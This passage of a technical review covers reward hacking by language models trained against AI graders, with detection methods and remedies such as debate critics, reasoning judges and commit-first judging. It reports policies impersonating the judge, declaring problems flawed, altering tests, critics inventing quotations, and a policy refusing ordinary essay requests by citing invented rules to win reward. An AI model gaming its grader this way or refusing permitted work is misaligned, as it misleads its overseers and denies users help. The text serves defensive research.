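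They tested this on mathematics and programming problems whose prompts contained a disguised hint giving away the answer, and on multiple-choice logic questions that a model could guess. A response to a leaked problem counted as an exploit if the model was right with the true hint but wrong when given a false one. On logic and code, the fingerprints reached an F1 of about 80%. An earlier method, which cuts the reasoning short to see how early the policy can answer, reached about 60%. A language model reading the reasoning scored about 40% on logic and 10% on code.

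On code, the simulated expert rated 94% to 100% of the examples from the better cluster as honest, but the test with false hints showed that 55% to 59% were. Performance on mathematics also fell once more than 90% of responses were exploits, because the method tends to split responses into groups of similar size.

These graders could all understand the answers they scored. The accepted final answers were right, and the detector had to determine whether the policy had reached them by solving the problem. When a grader has limited understanding, the accepted answer may be a wrong but honest attempt, and its fingerprint may look like that of any other attempt. The probe that failed on Wen and colleagues' programming policy may have failed for this reason. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) reports that signs of exploitation often appear inside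 a model before they appear in its text, but its evidence comes from a single benchmark.

An agent built on a language model can also detect exploitation from training logs. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a bonus to a judge's score when an output had a particular surface feature, such as self-praise or certain words. In six of eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bonus. They then gave the agent the prompts, outputs, scores and rubrics from those six runs, without mentioning the bonus. The agent compared early outputs with late ones, guessed what had changed, measured it, and narrowed down when it began. The best version of the agent dated the start of the exploitation to within 16 steps in five runs, and was 82 steps late in the sixth, where the start was gradual. Two monitors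 that judged each step in isolation missed three of the six.

Comparing early and late outputs is good practice for people too. But these planted flaws rewarded features that anyone can see, and the judge otherwise understood the task. The results also don't measure false alarms, because all six runs contained exploitation.

Language models can also look for exploits in single transcripts. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on 5,021 transcripts. The best had an AUC of 0.962 and wrongly flagged 3.5% of clean transcripts. If 100 of 10,000 outputs were exploits, that rate would produce about 350 false alarms. The four strongest models with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 points less accurate on long transcripts with tool use than on the rest. The exploits included padding, hard-coded answers and altered tests, which a detector can recognise if it understands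 the transcript. A detector that understands Swahili as poorly as the grader does would probably miss the same errors.

Mahmoud and colleagues tested a signal for when to stop training, using a grader that misread many answers. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled ten answers to each question, and measured how much less likely the policy was to write those answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to do what the rubric asks without being prompted. In each of four runs, the gap's movement correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 with the score from a stronger panel of graders. Under the weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini, the gap stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training reward kept rising almost to the end. The signal needs no labels, but it can't identify what went wrong or detect a fault in the rubric.

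### An accidental case

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes unplanned exploitation in one of 16 training runs, which combined four models with four reward mixtures. In that run, Qwen3-4B answered questions from the HotpotQA dataset, and GPT-4o compared its answers with the correct ones. After about 400 steps, Qwen3-4B's score on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions it had never trained on, jumped from about 5% to about 95%. Nothing similar happened in the other 15 runs.

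Su first searched the model's answers to a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training for the reference answer or its main words. Only 6.7% of the answers contained either, though GPT-4o marked 31.3% correct. (Su doesn't explain in the post why 31.3% is so far below the 95% on the training curve.) Su then had GPT-4o judge the same answers five more times. It marked an average of 33.1% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points, which ruled out noise in its grading as the explanation.

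Su then counted surface features. On HotpotQA, 59% of the policy's answers had headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had an invented section of "key context". Finally, Su had other models reformat the answers with headings and lists, without changing the facts, and graded them again.

| Answers marked correct | As written | Reformatted by GPT-4o | Reformatted by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
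| Untrained model, SimpleQA | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| Exploiting policy, SimpleQA | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| Untrained model, HotpotQA | 24.0% | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| Exploiting policy, HotpotQA | 50.7% | 46.7% | 45.3% |

Su concludes that the judge favours structured answers and that the policy had already learned the style the judge prefers. The figures mostly fit this explanation, but GPT-4o's reformatting raised the exploiting policy's SimpleQA score by 10 points, nearly as much as it raised the untrained model's. The reformatting models may also have corrected some answers, and Su doesn't report how many of the reformatted answers contained the reference answer. The search for reference answers is therefore the strongest evidence in the account.

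This judge was given the correct answer, so the case doesn't test a grader with limited knowledge. Su later switched to a much shorter grading prompt and never saw the problem again. That is encouraging, but if each run has a 1 in 16 chance of going wrong, there is still about a 14% chance that 30 further runs would all avoid the problem.

### From symptoms to next checks

| Symptom | Likely causes | Next check |
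|---|---|---|
| Reward and false acceptance rise, true accuracy is flat or falls | The policy is exploiting a blind spot | Read accepted wrong outputs, slice by slice |
| Reward jumps after a long plateau | The policy has found a trick, or a real new skill | Match answers with references and compare outputs from before and after the jump |
| False acceptance rises on training questions only | The policy has memorised which wrong answers pass | Label more training outputs and rephrase the questions |
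| Outputs get longer, tidier or more self-congratulatory | The grader rewards the feature, or the answers are fuller | Remove the feature, keep the content and grade again |
| The output language changes | The grader doesn't check the language, or scores some languages too high | Identify languages by slice and grade the same content in each |
| Tool calls fall while reward rises | The policy is guessing the most common answer | Measure accuracy for each type of answer |
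| The score holds after someone damages the content | The grader isn't reading that content | Give the grader a reference or source and repeat the test |
| Accuracy is steady but one category of answers disappears | The grader rejects good work of that kind | Grade known correct answers from the category |
| Two judges agree but experts don't | The judges share an error, or the experts apply another standard | Have a second expert settle a sample, using sources or tests |
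| Labelled accuracy drops suddenly but the outputs read well | A format change has broken the labelling | Recheck 50 labels by hand |

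## Changing the grader or the training

A trainer who has true labels should reward correct answers directly, because that works better than any fix to the grader. Without labels, the trainer can give the grader new information, make it use the information it already has, limit how far the policy is optimized against the grader's score, or train the policy to write work that a weaker grader can check. Most of these remedies help more when the grader overlooks things than when it lacks the information to judge them.

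### A critic that argues against each answer

In a debate, a critic argues against the policy's answer before the judge decides. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018. The hope is that a judge who can't find an error alone can confirm one that the critic points out. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a policy this way on hard competition-style mathematics problems. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model supplies the reward. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results, except in one comparison run.

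The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training and could solve about 67% of the held-out problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

1. The policy, acting as solver, reasons privately and writes a solution.
2. The same policy, acting as critic, reads the solution and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
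3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. If six of the eight votes accept the solution, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

The baseline had no critic, so the judge read only the solution.

To see whether the judge was getting worse, Kenton and colleagues tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between its verdicts and the truth. Suppose that a share $p$ of all answers are correct and the judge accepts a share $q$ of all answers. If it accepts a share $t$ of the correct answers and a share $f$ of the wrong ones,

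$$\text{MCC} = (t - f)\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}}$$

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. In an invented example, a judge grades 70 correct answers and 30 wrong ones, and accepts 60 of the correct ones and 8 of the wrong ones. Its MCC is 0.58. If it later accepts 69 of the correct answers and 27 of the wrong ones, its accuracy falls only from 82% to 72%, but its MCC falls to 0.20. The MCC also falls if a judge starts rejecting good answers, so it can reveal exploitation by a critic as well as by a solver.

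Without the critic, the reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell, and accuracy peaked and then declined. The policy learned to insert remarks written as if by the judge or the critic. About 90% of its outputs contained such remarks when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. It also learned to declare problems flawed. The judge's written verdicts shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

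With the critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer and the impersonation didn't appear. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the reward came from the correct answers, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between an AI judge and true labels. Accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued, which is more useful because someone training without labels can't tell when to stop.

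These figures pool four runs with a critic and three without, while the true-label figure comes from one run. Slower training is also a possible confound. To keep the two roles stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter in the debate runs, and only half of each batch trained the solver. At any given step, the solver had therefore trained much less than in the baseline, which could have delayed exploitation by itself. Slow training is probably not the whole explanation, though, because the solver and critic both seemed to stop improving about 40% of the way through, and accuracy didn't collapse afterwards. A baseline with the lower learning rate would settle the question, but the paper doesn't report one.

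### When the critic exploits the judge

The critic is also rewarded for misleading the judge, since it gets more reward whenever the judge rejects a solution, right or wrong. In early runs without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Word limits fixed this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that training with debate will lead to exploitation unless something restricts the players.

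Even with a limit, the critic learned to quibble over the wording of problems. Its prompt included an instruction to confirm correct solutions, which it often did early in training but rarely by the end. A prompt with only an instruction to make the strongest case against the solution produced the same behaviour.

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words. The policy exploited this judge faster, and the critic invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver answer the critic in an added round brought accuracy nearly back to its level with the stronger judge and no rebuttal. A rebuttal made no difference with the stronger judge. The result doesn't show whether the judge's skill or the capability gap matters more, because weakening the judge also widened the gap.

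Several other remedies did no better than the baseline:

- When the judge chose the better of two solutions, the policy exploited it faster, because the choice depended on things other than correctness.
- When the solver had to write short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and fell sooner. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the format took capacity away from the mathematics.
- Debates that allowed draws, or that used an outside model as an untrained critic, did about as well as the baseline or worse.

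Wells and colleagues (2026), whose work Kenton and colleagues compare with their own, also trained debaters on mathematics under a weaker judge. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious criticisms, and the judge's verdicts got worse. The policy could already solve most of the problems, so Wells and colleagues limited the length of its reasoning. That may explain part of the difference from Kenton and colleagues' results, because if most solutions are right, a critic seldom has a real error to report and can earn reward only by making one up. The solver can still improve if the judge rejects correct solutions less often than wrong ones.

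### Which judges a critic can help

A trainer can test some of this before training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used five pairs of models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. In each pair, the stronger model proposed an answer and the weaker one judged it. The study compared debate with a format in which the proposer argues for its answer without a reply. It measured macro-F1, the average of the judge's F1 scores on correct and on incorrect answers. The last column shows how many of the judge's correct verdicts came from checking the answer itself, first without a critic and then with one.

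| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain in macro-F1 (points) | Judge checked the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the prompt | 99% → 98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 (could be chance) | 82% → 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

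In the first three pairs, the critic distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than the judge did, and the judge treated the critique as a claim to check. The false-acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 points. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the critique. Nearly all the benefit came from the first critique, and rebuttals added nothing.

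Both conditions are easy to measure on a few hundred labelled answers by scoring the critic's and the judge's verdicts separately and reading some of the judge's explanations. But five pairs are too few to establish a rule. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post that Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal rewrote in June 2026 after adding a mathematics task, describes the condition differently, as a minimum level of ability in the judge. If so, graders with only partial understanding could benefit least, even though they most need help. Elasky and colleagues also didn't train a policy, so their results show better labels but don't establish that the grader is harder to exploit.

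### Judges that reason before scoring

A judge that reasons before scoring gets no new information, but it may use what it has better. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this on general requests to an assistant. They treated a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard and fine-tuned small Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others learned from the large model's reasoning and wrote out their own first. The researchers then used each judge to train policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps.

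Every policy trained under a judge that didn't reason ended up with near-maximum rewards from that judge but low gold-standard scores. Larger judges only delayed this. Under reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold-standard score kept rising, slowly at first and then sharply after 700 to 1,000 steps.

Liu and colleagues then read the outputs and found that a Llama policy with 8 billion parameters had learned to refuse ordinary requests. Asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, it replied that platform rules forbade writing essays. It followed this with a fake end-of-response marker, a note praising the refusal, and an invented rule that banned exactly what the user had asked for. The gold-standard judge accepted the invented rule and suggested a score of 9. All 100 outputs Liu and colleagues inspected used this strategy.

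The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares answers in pairs, this policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 and just below o3. A policy trained with a pairwise judge did about as well as o3 on creative writing and hard technical requests. It also used fake end markers, and it invented requirements that only its own answer met. Liu and colleagues had already told the judges to score adversarial outputs low, and rewriting the gold-standard judge's prompt to target this trick didn't stop it either.

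A reasoning judge therefore fixed the disagreement between the small judge and the large one, but not the large judge's own blind spots. Training the reasoning judge on examples of the large judge's reasoning may even have helped the policy find them. Reasoning judges trained without those examples produced policies that fooled only the judge used in training, although the smaller one agreed with the gold standard almost as well (85.1 against 85.9, out of a perfect 100).

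Agreement on fixed outputs was in general a poor guide to whether policies would exploit a judge. A 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't reason scored 87.8 on the same scale, or 89.7 with a rubric for each request, and policies exploited it either way. The length of the reasoning mattered more. Policies did best under judges that reasoned for about 980 tokens and worst under those that used about 40. With the extra reasoning, serving the judges took as many GPUs as training the policy.

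### A judge that answers first

A judge that can solve a problem may still accept a wrong answer to it, because reading the answer influences how it works through the problem. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Qwen3 models answer school mathematics problems, judge their own answers, and train on the verdicts. The models had to answer without reasoning, which kept their accuracy near 20%. Training raised the judge's acceptance rate from 72% to 94% but did not change accuracy.

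Other judges also passed wrong answers. Zhou rescored the answers with judges from three model families and accepted only those that all three passed. The panel still passed 55% of the wrong answers in one run and an average of 65% over three runs. Training against such a panel didn't help.

Zhou then compared two ways of making the judge solve the problem. The judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers when it was told to work through the problem with the policy's answer in view. It accepted 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the policy's, and accept only a match. The second method kept false acceptances at zero when it was used as the training reward.

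There is a simple reason why this works. A judge that commits independently can accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so

$$\text{false-acceptance rate} \leq 1 - a$$

where $a$ is the judge's own accuracy on the problems that the policy got wrong. Here the limit was 7%. A judge that claims to solve problems independently but accepts 71.9% must be taking its answer from the policy.

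The method is weaker when the judge can't solve the problems itself. Zhou's judge could solve 93% of the problems that the policy got wrong, so it had the knowledge but wasn't using it. A judge that can solve only half of them could accept up to half of the wrong answers, and it would also reject correct answers to problems it can't solve. The highest reward goes to whichever answer the judge gives most often, so a policy that is better than its judge would learn to copy the judge's mistakes. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the policy ended up much better than its judge.

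*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) reports both outcomes in code. In each run, a model wrote 96 programs over twelve rounds, and each round built on the two programs that scored best on visible tests and a judge's rating. The model's weights didn't change. The table shows how many programs scored high but failed hidden tests in two runs of each kind.

| Task | Ordinary judge | Judge that answers first |
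|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Reading durations from text | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

On the first task, the winning program also merged intervals that didn't touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4. The ordinary judge found the line that caused this, described what it did and praised it. On the second task, the judge's solution was wrong because it accepted badly formed durations. By the end of one run, the programs passed the same share of hidden tests as the judge's solution, 66.7%.

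Gozel suggests checking beforehand whether the judge can solve the tasks, which cost 15 pence for the larger judge. That judge solved the duration task in none of three attempts, which correctly predicted the method's failure there. But it solved the interval task in only one of three, and the method worked perfectly on that task. The judge uses a single solution for the whole run, so the good result may have depended on that solution happening to be correct. A trainer should sample several solutions per task and use the method only where nearly all of them are right.

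### Limiting how far the policy moves

A trainer can also leave the grader alone and restrict the policy. The usual way is to subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. If $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty, training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the two policies' probabilities differ. The best policy under this objective gives output $y$ a probability proportional to

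$$\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model uses a certain trick in one answer in 1,000, and the trick earns 0.5 more than an honest answer. The trick's share of answers rises to only 0.3% with $\beta = 0.5$, but to 13% with $\beta = 0.1$ and 96% with $\beta = 0.05$. The penalty doesn't help the grader distinguish tricks from good answers, so it would hold back a rare but excellent answer with the same reward advantage just as much, and a penalty strong enough to stop every exploit may also stop most of the learning.

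Liu and colleagues tried penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 with their largest non-reasoning judge, and the policy exploited the judge at every weight. Gao and colleagues had earlier found no measurable benefit from such a penalty in their experiments on reward models.

Early stopping means ending the run before exploitation outweighs learning. It has no downside if the trainer knows when the output's actual quality peaks, but the reward keeps rising past that point, so it doesn't show when to stop. The peak came later with larger judges in Liu and colleagues' runs, and sooner when Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of their problems. A stopping point found in one run may therefore be wrong for the next.

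A small labelled set can show a collapse in accuracy, but finding the peak takes many more labels. To detect a fall from 72.6% to 70% with 80% probability, a trainer would need about 4,700 labelled answers at each of the two checkpoints, or fewer if both are tested on the same questions. A second judge cannot replace these labels. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, a trainer who used gpt-oss-120b to choose a checkpoint would have picked one that refused to write essays.

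Another approach lowers the reward when the grader seems unsure. One simple version scores each output with several graders and subtracts the standard deviation of their scores from the average. If three graders give an answer 0.95, 0.90 and 0.55, its reward falls from 0.80 to 0.58, which is lower than the reward for an answer that all three score 0.75. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) describes a more elaborate version that combines disagreement among the agent's own value estimates with disagreement among simulated human annotators. This version reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% in tests on grid worlds and simulated robots.

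The method assumes that rewards are least accurate where the estimates disagree. That assumption suits an agent exploring unfamiliar states, but language model judges can all make the same mistake. In one of Zhou's runs, all three judges accepted 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected if their errors were independent. A discount for disagreement would not have lowered the reward for those answers. The discount could also penalise good work that only one grader understands.

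### Answers that a weaker grader can check

Instead of improving the grader, a trainer can reward the policy for being easy to check. In the main example, Kirchner and colleagues' 2024 work, the policy had a helpful role, in which it earned reward for correct solutions that a small grader accepted, and another in which it tried to fool that grader. The researchers retrained the grader on solutions from both roles.

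During training, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful solutions, but the policy solved fewer problems than one rewarded only for correct answers. The method also needed true labels, both to reward the two roles and to retrain the grader. It therefore suits a trainer who has labels now but wants people or weaker models to be able to check the policy's work later on similar problems without labels.

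There is little evidence that outputs can be made readable without labels. Kenton and colleagues required numbered steps to make solutions easier for a fixed judge to check, but this made exploitation worse. Theorists have since designed a debate between a prover and an estimator to discourage arguments that persuade a judge who can't evaluate them. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained agents to play such a game. The agents exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into strategies that conveyed no information.

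### Choosing a remedy

The best remedies for a grader that barely reads a language don't require it to read better. For example, a language identifier and a word aligner repaired the translation reward. Replacing the grader with one that knows the language well would be better still, because the judge's skill predicted fairly well how badly policies exploited it. A critic is unlikely to help. It may know more Swahili than the judge, but a judge that can't confirm a mistranslation has to trust the critic, as the judges in Elasky and colleagues' unsuccessful pairs mostly did. Having the grader answer first doesn't suit open-ended writing in any language, because two good answers seldom match. If no competent grader exists, the safest choice is to leave the language out of this stage of training.

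When the output is a program, adding more tests should come first, since they provide information that rereading the code cannot. After that, a critic is promising because the trainer can require it to support its claim with an input on which the program fails. Running the program on that input shows whether it crashes or gives the output the critic described, but the trainer still needs a way to determine the correct output. For small, well-defined tasks, a judge that solves the task before grading adds little compute, since it can check every program in the group against a single solution.

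Expert text is harder. In the warfarin example, a critic could claim that the correct answer swaps the two drugs, and a judge that doesn't know pharmacology couldn't tell that the claim was false. The judge could check it against a trusted reference, such as a drug-interaction database, so the trainer should give the judge sources before adding a critic. For questions with short answers, the trainer can test whether the judge knows the subject by having it answer a labelled sample. If the judge does well, having it answer each question before grading should work well. If the policy knows more than the judge, it may work better to reward the policy for matching its own majority answer, as Yue and Vance did, if the policy is usually right when its samples agree.

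Critics are best suited to long reports, because the judge can often understand the crucial passage once the critic points to it. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes experiments in which the judge can't see a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words but the debaters can show it certified quotations. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate can beat one-sided argument in such experiments, but its advantage shrinks when the judge can read the whole text. A trainer could similarly require the critic to quote both the report and the source that the report misuses, and have a program check that the quotations are genuine. This would prevent invented quotations, which Kenton and colleagues' critic used against a weak judge, but not genuine quotations that mislead. Nobody appears to have trained a policy to write full-length reports this way.
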